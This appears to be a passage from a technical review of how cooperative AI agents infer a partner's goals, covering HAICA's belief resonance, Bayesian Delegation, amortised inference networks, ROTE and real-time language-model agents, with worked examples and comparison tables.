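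Some philosophers think that people understand each other in much the same way. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which applies this "simulation theory" to artificial agents, traces it to a 1986 proposal by Robert Gordon. An agent can also simulate others with a learned policy. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent adjusts its guess at another player's goal until its own policy, given that goal, makes the player's actions as likely as possible.

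Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, used the idea in HAICA (hierarchical active inference for collaborative agents), a model for agents that cook together in simulated kitchens. They describe its inference as satisficing. They wanted agents that could coordinate while they work, and considered full inverse planning too slow for that.

HAICA still does some searching. To predict a partner's next step towards the tomato, the observer can use the same A* search that finds its own route there. This search only has to cover positions on the floor, which in the earlier example kitchen means 30 squares instead of six million states.

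### One update

HAICA replaces the soft-max likelihood with a fixed number:

P(a | i, g, o) = 0.9 if a = a*

Here a* is the action the observer would take in situation o if it had intention i and goal g. The 0.9 sets how similar the observer assumes the partner is to itself, and a designer can lower it for a less similar partner. The agents have six actions: four moves, interacting with an object, and waiting. The examples below assume the five actions other than a* share the remaining 0.1 equally, so each has a probability of 0.02.

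Suppose the partner is in the corridor again, with the tomato to its left and the lettuce to its right, and steps left. The observer would also step left if it wanted the tomato, so the likelihood of this step is 0.9 if the partner wants the tomato and 0.02 if it wants the lettuce. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the tomato a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98.

If the observer kept multiplying these numbers, it would soon be so certain of the tomato that it would take a long time to notice a change of mind. HAICA therefore passes the result through a second formula after every update:

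P′(i) ∝ exp(k (P(i) + μ))

The sharpness k is 2, and μ, a small amount of noise, is 0.1. (The paper writes k as β, but it is not the rationality parameter.) In the example, this lowers the probability of the tomato from 0.98 to 0.87. With two intentions, the result cannot exceed 0.88, however long the partner walks left.

| Partner's steps so far | Probability of the tomato, Bayes' rule alone | With the extra soft-max |
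|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Left, left | 0.9995 | 0.88 |
| Left, left, right | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Left, left, right, right | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Pöppel and colleagues explain that the noise keeps every intention probable enough for the observer to react quickly. In the formula as printed, though, μ is the same for every intention, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Unless the program draws a different random μ for each intention, only the soft-max keeps every intention probable enough.

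The observer reacts quickly but has a short memory. If the partner steps back once to let someone pass, the observer concludes that the partner now wants the lettuce. Older evidence also fades when nothing contradicts it. After the first left step, four more steps that fit both intentions equally well would lower the tomato's probability from 0.87 to 0.73, whereas Bayes' rule alone would leave it unchanged.

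The fading is much faster with more intentions. With 12, even an intention inferred with certainty has a probability of only 0.40 after the soft-max, and two uninformative steps reduce that to 0.10, barely above the 0.08 it would have if all 12 were equally likely. An observer like this would probably lose the evidence from the ignored shortcut, which people in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment remembered. It can still rank the intentions usefully after each informative action, but its numbers aren't reliable probabilities.

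### Where one predicted action is not enough

The rule works best when each intention has one obvious next step. It is less reliable when several steps are equally good, because the observer's search returns only one of them. This can happen in the earlier example, where the partner steps forward and the plate is straight ahead, the tomato is ahead to the left and the lettuce is ahead to the right.

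If the observer would itself step forward to reach the plate, left to reach the tomato and right to reach the lettuce, it gives the partner's forward step a probability of 0.9 if the goal is the plate and 0.02 if it is either vegetable. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the plate from one in three to 0.96, compared with the 0.47 that Ramírez and Geffner's formula gave. But most of the shortest routes to the tomato also begin with a step forward. If the observer's search happened to put forward steps first, all three likelihoods would be 0.9 and the observer would learn nothing. The inference therefore depends on how the search breaks ties between equally short routes, which has nothing to do with the partner.

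The rule also treats every unexpected action as equally unlikely, so a slightly longer route counts against an intention as heavily as walking the wrong way. A designer could reduce both problems by finding all the best next steps and dividing the 0.9 among them, though the search would take longer. Pöppel and colleagues point out that a handcrafted or learned likelihood could also replace their rule.

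Reusing the observer's own planning has practical advantages beyond speed. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025), from the same research group, notes that inferences are easier for the observer to use when they are in the same terms as its plans, and that improving the planner also improves the inference. The observer can also infer only what matters for its own next decision. If it only needs to know whether the partner is heading for the tomatoes or the onions, it can largely ignore movement towards anything else. The group was still building agents of this kind when the article appeared.

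### Letting the partner's intention influence the observer's own

Bayesian Delegation infers who is doing what, then plans the observer's best response. HAICA skips this planning step too and lets the inferred intention shift the observer's own intention directly, which Pöppel and colleagues call belief resonance.

A HAICA agent keeps one probability distribution over its own possible goals, such as making onion or tomato soup, and another over its own possible intentions, such as fetching an onion or using the pot. It updates each distribution using top-down predictions and bottom-up evidence. An order for tomato soup makes that goal more likely, which in turn makes fetching a tomato more likely. The evidence comes mainly from simple checks of what the agent can do at the moment. For example, an agent with full hands can't pick anything up, so the intention to pick something up scores zero.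 The agent then acts on its most probable intention.

The agent knows which steps a recipe such as tomato soup involves, but it isn't told their order. The checks rule out steps that aren't possible yet.

Belief resonance adds the partner's inferred intentions as a third source. For each intention, the agent makes two adjustments:

P′ = P⁺ + SP × (Q − P⁺)

P = P′ + K × (P⁻ − P′)

P⁺ is the prediction, Q is the probability that the partner has this intention, and P⁻ is the evidence. When the susceptibility parameter SP is zero, the agent ignores what it has inferred about its partner, and when SP is one, the partner's inferred intention replaces the agent's own prediction. The weight K grows when the prediction is uncertain or disagrees with the evidence.

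Suppose an agent is equally inclined to fetch a tomato and a plate, and infers with a probability of 0.87 that its partner is fetching a plate. With a susceptibility of 0.4, its own inclination to fetch a plate rises from 0.50 to 0.65. But something is blocking its path to the plates, so the evidence favours the tomato by 0.75 to 0.25. If K is 0.5, its inclination to fetch the tomato becomes 0.35 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.35) = 0.55, and it fetches the tomato.

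The preprint and the published article both print the last difference reversed, as P′ − P⁻. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would push the agent away from the evidence, lowering the tomato to 0.15 in the example and sending the agent towards plates it can't reach. Pöppel and colleagues also state that their rule reduces to the version without resonance when the susceptibility is zero, which is true only with the sign shown above. Anyone who reimplements the model from the paper should correct the sign.

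The order of the two adjustments also matters. When the researchers applied the partner's influence after the evidence instead of before it, teams did reasonably well only if susceptibility was zero or very low. In three of the five kitchens, most teams in which either agent's susceptibility exceeded 0.5 failed to complete any orders. The partner's intention could override the check on what was possible, so agents chose actions they couldn't carry out.

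Resonance makes an agent more likely to do what its partner is doing, which isn't always helpful. It can help when making soup, which needs three onions or three tomatoes, because both agents can fetch the same ingredient. In the corridor, where there is only one tomato, the observer should infer that its partner wants it and go for the lettuce. A HAICA agent would at first favour the tomato too, and would go for the lettuce only when its checks showed that the tomato was no longer available.

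### Speed and success compared with Bayesian Delegation

Pöppel and colleagues compared HAICA with Bayesian Delegation on the three salad recipes and three kitchens that Wang and colleagues had used. They ran the original code for Bayesian Delegation and put HAICA agents into the same simulation. Each of the nine combinations of recipe and kitchen had 20 runs with different random seeds, and a run failed if the agents hadn't delivered everything within 100 steps.

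They also gave Bayesian Delegation smaller planning budgets. Its planner estimates the value of an action by simulating what could follow. By default, it runs up to 100 simulations of up to 75 steps each. One reduced budget allowed two simulations of ten steps each, and the other allowed one simulation of a single step.

| Method | Steps | Successful runs | Seconds per step | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
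| HAICA, no resonance | 71.41 | 76% | 0.02 | 1.54 |
| HAICA, tuned susceptibility | 60.79 | 89% | 0.02 | 1.32 |
| Bayesian Delegation, default | 36.52 | 92% | 55.87 | 2,111.55 |
| Bayesian Delegation, 10 steps, 2 simulations | 51.02 | 86% | 1.29 | 67.14 |
| Bayesian Delegation, 1 step, 1 simulation | 77.12 | 53% | 0.27 | 21.40 |

The time per step includes both agents' decisions and updating the kitchen, so one Bayesian Delegation agent took about 28 seconds to choose an action, and one HAICA agent took about 0.01 seconds.

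Tuned HAICA succeeded almost as often as Bayesian Delegation with its default budget, and the difference of three percentage points is about one standard error. But tuned HAICA took 24 more steps, a difference of more than ten standard errors. Bayesian Delegation with the smallest planning budget did worse than HAICA without resonance on every measure, so cutting the planner's simulations is useful only up to a point.

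The averages don't show how results differed between recipes. With a single tomato salad, every team except HAICA without resonance succeeded every time. When the agents had to make two separate salads, HAICA always did worse than Bayesian Delegation. Tuned HAICA did better on the mixed salad in the open kitchen and in the one with a narrow gap, which were the hardest combinations for Bayesian Delegation.

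The tuned result probably overstates HAICA's performance. The researchers tested all 66 pairs of susceptibilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, ignoring order, and reported the best pair for each scenario. They used the same runs to choose the pair and to measure its success. If susceptibility had no effect and every pair had a 76% chance of success on each independent run, there would be an 87% chance of at least one pair succeeding in 19 or more of its 20 runs. Choosing the luckiest pairs could therefore explain the whole improvement from 76% to 89%.

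The best pairs don't follow a clear pattern either. In the fully divided kitchen, they were 0.3 and 1.0 for the tomato salad, 0.8 and 1.0 for the two salads, and 0 and 0.3 for the mixed salad. Pöppel and colleagues observed that susceptibility seemed to have little effect on success except with the mixed salad, where lower values were better. It would be fairer to choose one pair in advance and test it on new runs. Until someone does that, 76% is the safer estimate for an agent in a kitchen it hasn't been tuned for. Agents without resonance ignore their partner's inferred intentions, so 76% is also what HAICA achieves with its checks on possible actions alone.

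The difference in running time comes partly from how the two methods choose actions. Bayesian Delegation uses its planner both to interpret the partner and to choose the observer's actions. HAICA also uses less computation to choose its own actions, because it finds a path without considering where the partner is likely to move next. Pöppel and colleagues suggest that HAICA could use Bayesian Delegation's planner for both purposes, which would make the two systems very similar. Measuring the effect of the inference rule alone would require changing that rule while keeping the method of choosing actions the same.

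### When a slower method finishes first

Bayesian Delegation needs fewer steps but more computing time for each. Which method finishes first depends on how long an action takes in the real world. If the kitchen stands still while the agents compute, the total time is:

total time = number of steps × (computing time per step + d)

Here d is the time in seconds that one action takes to carry out. Setting the totals for tuned HAICA and Bayesian Delegation's middle budget equal gives:

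60.79 × (0.02 + d) = 51.02 × (1.29 + d)

The solution is d ≈ 6.6 seconds. If actions take less time than that, HAICA finishes first, and if they take longer, the saved steps make up for the slower planning. The same calculation for the default budget gives about 84 seconds, but at that duration the middle budget is faster than both HAICA and the default. The default becomes fastest only when each action takes more than about 136 seconds.

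These thresholds depend heavily on how the methods are set up:

| Setting | Middle budget beats HAICA above | Default budget beats HAICA above |
|---|---|---|
| As measured, tuned HAICA | 6.6 s | 84 s |
| HAICA without resonance | 3.2 s | 58 s |
| Both agents compute at the same time | 3.3 s | 42 s |
| Planner runs ten times as fast | 0.55 s | 8.4 s |

As the last row shows, the run times are for particular programs on one desktop processor. A faster implementation of Bayesian Delegation could change which method is preferable in a real kitchen, even though the agents would still take the same number of steps. The second row is more relevant for a designer who can't tune susceptibility in advance.

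A step across a kitchen takes well under a second. If d is half a second, tuned HAICA finishes in about 32 seconds, the middle budget in 91 seconds, and the default in 34 minutes. Bayesian Delegation's advantage would matter more for a robot whose actions each take ten seconds, such as one carrying heavy parts across a workshop.

The average number of steps understates the time lost to failures, because a failed run stops at 100 steps. The team might have needed 150 steps or might never have finished. If each failure counts as 100 steps, the averages in the comparison imply that tuned HAICA took about 56 steps in the runs it completed and default Bayesian Delegation about 31. If the salad has to be delivered eventually, the designer should add the expected time to recover from a failure to the total, which would favour the method that succeeds more often.

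The calculation understates the disadvantage of slow methods in most real kitchens, where things change while the agent is planning. Pöppel and colleagues point out that food can burn in that time, and that a human partner may have taken several more actions before the agent responds to the first. The agent's plan may then be based on a situation that no longer exists. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* describes two players in a cooking game who both wanted to pass through a narrow gap. Without speaking, one went straight through and the other moved aside, all in less than two seconds. A Bayesian Delegation agent with the middle budget, which needs roughly 0.6 seconds per decision, might keep up with that, but with the default budget it would still be planning its first move almost half a minute later.

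### Following a partner who knows more

Belief resonance has clearer benefits when one agent knows something the other doesn't. Pöppel and colleagues tested this with onion and tomato soups in five kitchens. A team had 400 steps to fill as many orders as it could, with two orders always open. Each onion soup earned 20 points and each tomato soup earned 15. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs.

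When both agents could see the orders, resonance hardly mattered. In the kitchen where teams scored highest, they averaged 268.5 points without resonance and 270.5 with the best pair of susceptibilities, a difference well within the margin of error. Even in a kitchen that separated the ingredients from the pots, agents without resonance worked together. An agent that couldn't do anything else useful with an onion put it on a shared counter, where the other agent could get it and cook it.

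In another condition, one agent couldn't see the orders and treated both soups as equally likely. Without resonance, the team's score fell. With the best susceptibilities, it recovered in four of the five kitchens, often nearly to the level of two informed agents. The best susceptibility was 0 or 0.1 for the informed agent and ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 for the other, depending on the kitchen, so in effect the informed agent led and the other followed.

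The researchers again chose these values using the test runs, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. But the pattern is more convincing than the one for salads, because it makes sense for the agent with less information to be the one that adapts.

The exception was the kitchen with separate halves. The researchers suspect that the agent next to the pots has little choice about what to cook, because it depends on what the other agent hands over. If the agent with the ingredients can't see the orders, it has to guess, and it can learn very little from its partner's actions. A better inference method might not help, because the partner's behaviour may not contain the missing information.

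Pöppel and colleagues also compared HAICA with agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning, using kitchens that served only onion soup. HAICA scored slightly lower in three kitchens and higher in a fourth, where the trained agents tended to wait for one pot to finish while the HAICA agents started filling the second. An optimal joint plan scored higher than HAICA in the two kitchens where it was feasible to compute one.

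### When both agents follow or undo each other's moves

Adopting a partner's inferred intention works only if one of the agents leads. In the soup kitchens, scores dropped sharply when both agents had susceptibilities above 0.6, and in the worst cases teams didn't complete a single order. Both agents kept replacing their own intentions with the ones they had just inferred for each other.

More reasoning about the partner doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in agents that use a large language model to predict their partner and choose a response. These agents follow the level-k scheme, in which a level-0 agent ignores its partner and a level-1 agent expects a level-0 partner.

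In a symmetrical soup kitchen with a limit of 100 steps, a level-0 agent and a level-1 agent finished in about 44 steps on average. Two level-1 agents averaged 96.4 steps, counting failures as 100, and two level-0 agents never finished. Pairs did well only when exactly one agent adapted to the other.

In a simpler game, two agents each choose A or B in 15 rounds and earn five points whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch after a failed round, so it keeps its own choice. When two level-1 agents play together, neither switches, and in the tests these pairs scored zero every time. A level-0 agent paired with a level-1 agent scored the full 75 points.

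Mu and colleagues address this with an agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts what a partner at level 0, 1 or 2 would do next, tracks which predictions were right, and responds accordingly. One version always uses the level with the fewest errors so far. The other picks a level at random, with weights, and each wrong prediction cuts that level's weight to 37% of its previous value. Both versions worked well with partners whose level was fixed. When two copies of the same version played together in the game with A and B, the first version scored zero and the second averaged 68 points. The first version's copies apparently kept changing their estimates in step, whereas random choices gave the second version's copies a chance to fall out of step.

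The problem is less severe when there are more ways to succeed. When the game had a third option and a setting made the language model's choices more random, two level-1 agents averaged 54 points. The problem may also be less severe in kitchens with spare counters and several pots.

Agents can also get stuck by undoing their own moves. In the salad kitchens there is only one of each item, so one HAICA agent may pick up the chopped lettuce while the other picks up the plate. Each recognises that it can't finish alone and puts its item down for the other. Then both pick something up again, and the cycle repeats. Pöppel and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the prior probability of any intention the agent had just abandoned, and of touching an item it had just put down. They say only these penalties give the agents a chance of escaping the cycle, and the agents still waste many actions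 before they do.

Wang and colleagues had measured this behaviour by counting "shuffles", actions that cancel the previous one, such as stepping left and then right. With two cooks, Bayesian Delegation averaged 1.0 shuffle per run, compared with 2.6 for the version that never updated its beliefs and 17.2 for the greedy version. Bayesian Delegation can get out of these situations because one cook will give way as long as that brings some sub-task closer to completion. Pöppel and colleagues didn't report shuffles for HAICA, but a designer who uses a similar method should count them, because a success rate can hide the coordination problem when a team shuffles for 40 steps but still delivers the salad.

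Randomness is a simple remedy here as well. If each agent holding an item decides by coin toss whether to put it down, exactly one of them will do so half the time. The chance that they are still stuck after four rounds is one in 16. Fixed roles avoid even this delay, but the agents need some way to agree on who leads. Pöppel and colleagues propose two other improvements for future work. Agents could stick to an intention until they complete it or it becomes impossible, and they could adjust their susceptibility to the partner they are working with.

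A more thorough solution is to plan for both agents again. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) has agents search a tree of possible futures, alternating between their own actions and those they expect from the other agent. The agents keep their own beliefs separate from what they think the other believes, so they don't confuse the partner's intentions with their own. The paper tests them on two small tasks, passing each other without colliding and foraging for apples. In a larger kitchen, the tree would grow quickly with the number of actions and steps considered, and the observer would again have to limit its planning to fit the time available.

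## Training a model in advance to make the inference

An observer can also do most of its computing before it meets its partner. In amortised inference, the designer simulates many partners, gives each one a goal, and trains a neural network to work out the goal from the actions. During the task, the observer only runs the network, which is fast if the network is small. The method is called amortised because the computing for simulation and training is spread over every later use, as accountants spread a cost over time.

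Suppose the designer trains the network on simulated partners in the corridor with the tomato and the lettuce, with β at 1 and half the partners wanting each vegetable. Of the partners that step left first, 88% want the tomato. Training usually penalises the network by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the true goal. If the network gives the tomato 0.88 after a left step, its average penalty is 0.37. Giving it 0.60 or 0.99 would raise the average penalty to 0.56. The average penalty is lowest at 0.88, the probability Bayes' rule gives, so a well-trained network approximates inverse planning without running a planner.

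The network also learns the assumptions built into the simulations. Some, such as the prior, are easy to change later. If a new partner takes the lettuce nine times out of ten, the observer can multiply the network's odds of 7.4 to 1 by the new prior odds of 1 to 9, which gives the tomato a probability of 0.45, as exact inference did. But a different β or a new wall changes the likelihoods, so the network would need new training data.

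### The Theory of Mind network

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential network of this kind, called ToMnet. The paper treats the problem as meta-learning, or learning how to learn about new agents. The network's weights store what the agents in the training set have in common, and a separate set of numbers, the agent embedding, summarises what the network has observed about one particular agent. When trained on agents that could see only part of their world, ToMnet learned without explicit instruction that agents can hold false beliefs.

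Later systems still use ToMnet's design as a component. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends it to several teammates and combines it with diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. On its own, ToMnet now often serves as a baseline for methods that combine a network with planning or use a language model.

In another successor, *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns to infer goals and beliefs from its own past behaviour, then applies the same network to others. It therefore doesn't need examples of other agents with known goals. This is a trained version of the idea behind HAICA, and it also relies on the partner behaving like the observer. In simulated combat tasks, the method had a 54% higher win rate than existing decentralised methods after limited training.

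### Why errors grow outside the training set

Training keeps the network's average penalty low on the simulated episodes, but it does little to control the network's answers in situations those episodes didn't include, where it may give confident but wrong answers. An inverse planner can compute new plans for an unfamiliar kitchen, so its main risk is that its assumptions about the partner are wrong.

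Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents trained together adapt to each other's habits, so the situations they learn from depend on both of them. If an unfamiliar partner replaces one of the agents, the other can encounter situations it hasn't practised, even in a kitchen where it has trained.

Errors can then build on each other. A wrong inference leads the observer to do something unhelpful, the partner reacts, and the next situation is even less familiar. With a 1% chance of leaving familiar situations at each step, about 63% of runs would leave them within 100 steps.

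### Correcting the network with exact inference

One remedy is to use the network only to suggest hypotheses and a planner to evaluate them. The observer weights each hypothesis by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability that the network would suggest it, as in the Block Words algorithm.

Suppose the partner could want the tomato, the lettuce or a plate, all equally likely beforehand. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The observer draws ten suggestions from the network and gets the tomato six times, the lettuce three times and the plate once. The planner calculates that the observed actions have a likelihood of 0.1 if the partner wants either vegetable and 0.8 if the partner wants the plate. Because the equal priors cancel, each suggestion's weight is its likelihood divided by the probability the network gave it, which is 0.1/0.6 for each tomato,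 0.1/0.3 for each lettuce and 0.8/0.1 for the plate. The weights total 1, 1 and 8, so the plate has a probability of 0.8, although the network ranked it last.

However, ten draws would miss the plate 35% of the time, and the observer would then consider only the two vegetables. With so few goals, checking them all would be better. The method saves time when there are many goals and the network can narrow them down.

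*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on problems where agents reason about each other, which multiplies the planning required. In the paper's Construction game, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Bob doesn't know which blocks she wants, so an observer judging his intentions has to consider what he has inferred about hers. The 45 possible pairs of blocks and Bob's two possible aims give 90 hypotheses.

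The researchers generated training data with a planner and exact inference, first with Alice alone and then with both agents. In 100 test episodes, the combined method used only six of the 90 hypotheses and was about as accurate as exact inference. If each hypothesis took 20 milliseconds, an update would take 0.12 seconds instead of 1.8.

The network that suggested Alice's goal was right about 17% of the time, compared with the 2% expected from random guessing. If each suggestion independently had a 17% chance of being right, six suggestions would include her true goal 67% of the time, while six random ones would include it 13% of the time. ToMnet, which had no planner to check its answers, was much less accurate at inferring Bob's aim.

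In a second test, the observer predicted what drivers would do at an intersection where they couldn't see every car. Exact inference needed 72 hypotheses, and the combined method did about as well with nine. ToMnet's accuracy fell sharply as the cars got closer and the drivers had to coordinate. ToMnet never correctly predicted that a driver would honk to warn another.

The correction also helped outside the training set. All the training episodes had three attentive drivers. When Jha and colleagues added a fourth car or made one driver inattentive, the combined method still did much better than ToMnet.

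But these agents were all simulated, and exact inference had an accurate model of how they made decisions. The correction moves the network's answer towards the planner's, and the planner's answer may be wrong about a real person. The observer also has to reconsider the whole history at each step, because the network's new suggestions became much better as it saw more actions.

### Helping a builder whose goals can't be listed

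Checking individual suggestions helps less when there are so many possible goals that the observer is unlikely to think of exactly the right one. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) trained an assistant for this situation. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the design. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10^400 possible designs.

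The network predicts what belongs in each of the 1,100 cells rather than assigning a probability to each complete house. This takes only 11,000 probabilities, which are enough to judge the immediate value of an action because the team gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each mistake. If a block has a 70% chance of being correct, placing it gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

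This simplification loses some information about how the cells are related. If the house could be all stone or all wood, the network gives each wall cell even odds of being stone or wood, as it would if the person mixed the two at random. But once the person places a stone block, the network can update its predictions for every cell.

The same network also predicts the person's next action and suggests one for the assistant. Before each action during training, the assistant uses these predictions to run 100 simulations of what might happen, and the network learns to imitate the resulting choices. Training ran for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, for a total of about 8.2 million steps and 820 million simulations.

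The assistant's quality depended on the simulated people it trained with. The table shows how much of the house different builders completed alone.

| Builder | Completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build as well as possible | 97% | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The imitating builder learned from just 18 games by five people. It predicted people's next actions best, but its small errors seem to have accumulated over a game. Adding planning brought its speed close to real people's. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with other simulated builders, those trained with the near-optimal builders did worst, and those trained with the builders that combined imitation and planning generally did best.

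The final assistant reduced the number of blocks the combined builder had to place or break from 245 to 179, and built about a quarter of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper only reduced the number to 241. In a study, 16 people rated the final assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks when someone broke one or two misplaced ones.

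The assistant can work alongside a player in real time, running about 20 simulations per action on an older graphics card, the GeForce 1080 Ti. In tests with a simulated builder, it did just as well without simulations, using a single run of the network for each action. The test houses were new to it but came from the same collection as the training houses, so it is unclear how much it could help someone build something else, such as a bridge.

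### Choosing a strategy for an unfamiliar cook

A cook may not need to infer every detail of a partner's plan if it can recognise the partner's general strategy. Ni and colleagues used this idea in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They first trained ten pairs of cooks, with random bonuses for actions such as picking up plates so that they would develop different habits. They then grouped the pairs by how well their members worked with each other:

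similarity = total score after swapping partners / total score with the original partners

For example, if two pairs each score 200, then score 150 and 130 after swapping partners, their similarity is 280/400 = 0.7. For each group, the researchers trained one specialist to work with its members and one network to predict the members' next sub-task, such as fetching an onion. They also trained a general network on all the groups.

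When the observer meets a new partner, it runs all these networks at every step. It finds the group whose predictions have been closest to the general network's so far and acts as that group's specialist would. It has no evidence at the start, so it begins with a random specialist.

The researchers tested the method with ten unfamiliar partners and compared it with a single policy trained on the whole pool. The method did at least as well as the single policy in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In the hardest kitchen, both approaches improved as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the method of choosing a specialist improved more.

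It isn't clear how much of this benefit came from predicting intentions. The networks normally predicted which of 44 kinds of sub-task the partner was doing, but networks that predicted only the partner's next basic action, such as a step to the left, did almost as well. Recognising the partner's habits may be enough to choose a good specialist.

The unfamiliar partners were also fairly similar to the familiar ones, since they were trained with the same algorithm but different random bonuses. Ni and colleagues did not test the method with people, and in the training data they assumed that partners never change their minds on the way to a sub-task. A person who changes their mind partway, or who uses a strategy unlike any in the pool, would be a harder test.

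### Describing the partner as a short program

All these networks need new training for a substantially different task. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, avoid this by having a language model describe the partner's behaviour as a computer program. Their system, ROTE, works as follows:

1. The language model reads the partner's recent actions and writes 30 short Python programs that might produce them.
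2. ROTE gives each program a prior equal to the probability of the language model writing it.
3. It runs each program on the situations the partner faced. If the program predicts the partner's actual action, that action has a likelihood of 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. The other actions share ε equally.
4. It updates the programs' probabilities with Bayes' rule and replaces very poor ones.
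5. It runs the remaining programs to predict the next action, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

The likelihood works as it does in HAICA, but the prediction comes from a program written for the partner, so the partner doesn't have to behave like the observer.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a language model that predicted actions directly and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to suggest hypotheses for inverse planning. The table shows the proportion of correct predictions for each method's best setup.

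| Partner and prediction | ROTE | Direct prediction | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| People, several steps ahead | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Agents doing housework, next type of action | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The first two rows come from a grid world with six possible actions, where random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The other methods therefore predicted people's actions no better than random guessing.

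ROTE was about as accurate as 25 people who predicted the same players' next actions, although the people had also seen three earlier examples of each player's behaviour. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines. People were better at predicting goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and this is the behaviour that matters more to an observer trying to infer a goal. ROTE also doesn't output goals or beliefs directly, though an observer could run one of its programs forward to see what outcome it leads to.

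ROTE is relatively slow to make its first prediction because the language model has to write the programs, but running them afterwards takes very little time. ROTE can also reuse the programs in a new layout. In one test, it watched an agent for 20 steps, then predicted the agent's behaviour in a different grid without rewriting or reweighting them. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still did better than the other methods.

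The programs are only as good as the language model's interpretation. In one example, the model described an agent on patrol as exploring at random. In another, it invented a battery-charging routine that the agent didn't have.

### Language models under time pressure

A language model can also make the inference directly from a description of what the partner has done. Its developers have already trained it, so the designer only has to write a prompt. The difficulty is response time, which grows with the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model generates.

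In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much this delay matters. They used three games that kept running while the language model reasoned, including Overcooked with a scripted partner. They measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on the computer's speed. Each game advanced one step after a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000, whether or not the model had chosen an action. In Overcooked, the model's cook stood still if no action had been chosen.

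At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, these settings allow between 40 seconds and more than five minutes per step. Even so, the average score of an agent that always reasoned at length fell from 0.92 at the slowest setting to 0.05 at the fastest. An agent that answered quickly could keep up, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Cutting the slow model's reasoning short didn't help, because the model often hadn't reached a useful answer by then.

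Wen and colleagues therefore combined the two in a system called AgileThinker. A slow model reasons continuously about the longer-term plan. Near the end of each step, a fast model reads the current situation and the slow model's unfinished reasoning, then chooses an action. AgileThinker scored 0.58 at the fastest setting and 0.50 in the hardest games. Giving the fast model more time lets it react better, but leaves it less of the slow model's reasoning to read.

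They also tried having the slow model write a program to control the agent. This helped in a game about crossing a road, but in Overcooked, where the agent had to infer its partner's intentions, it did worse than choosing actions directly. ROTE's programs only have to describe what the partner does, which is easier.

A real kitchen allows much less time. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested limits of 50 to 400 tokens per step, or 0.5 to 4 seconds at the same illustrative speed. They trained a small language model on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned, showed it new events as they happened, and gradually reduced the time it had.

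The table shows the effect of adding each change in Snake with 100 tokens per step.

| Training | Score on practised tasks | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Also shows events during reasoning | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Also reduces the time gradually | 0.90 | 0.73 |

When the time budget fell from 400 tokens to 50, the fully trained model lost 18% of its reward on tasks it had practised across the two games. AgileThinker lost 60% with the same small model, which had practised only in games that paused while it thought. Training a model to manage its own time therefore seems more promising for short budgets than just adding a fast component. However, neither game involves a partner, so the model didn't have to infer anyone's intentions.

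The observer could also act on a network's fast estimate while an inverse planner checks it in the background. The partner may take several more steps before the planner finishes, so the observer would need to account for those steps before using the result.

### What preparation saves and what it costs

These methods differ in when the designer or observer pays for computation, and in how much of it they can reuse.

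| Method | Preparation | Run time | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | Model the task and the partner | Plan for each hypothesis | Change the model and plan again |
| Network with exact correction | Also simulate partners and train the network | Run the network and plan for a few hypotheses | Usually retrain, though the planner can correct some errors |
| Building assistant | Record people and train for millions of steps | Run the network once | Retrain for other kinds of structure |
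| Specialist cooks | Train partners, specialists and networks | Run several small networks | Repeat for each kitchen |
| ROTE | Choose a language model and write a prompt | Write programs once, then run them | Reuse programs if the partner's routine stays the same |
| Direct use of a language model | Write a prompt | Generate text for each decision | Change the prompt |

Ni and colleagues report that their specialist cooks took about two hours on a graphics processor to train the partners, one to two hours to train each specialist, and one to three hours to train the prediction networks. A kitchen with three groups of partners would therefore need about 6 to 11 hours of training.

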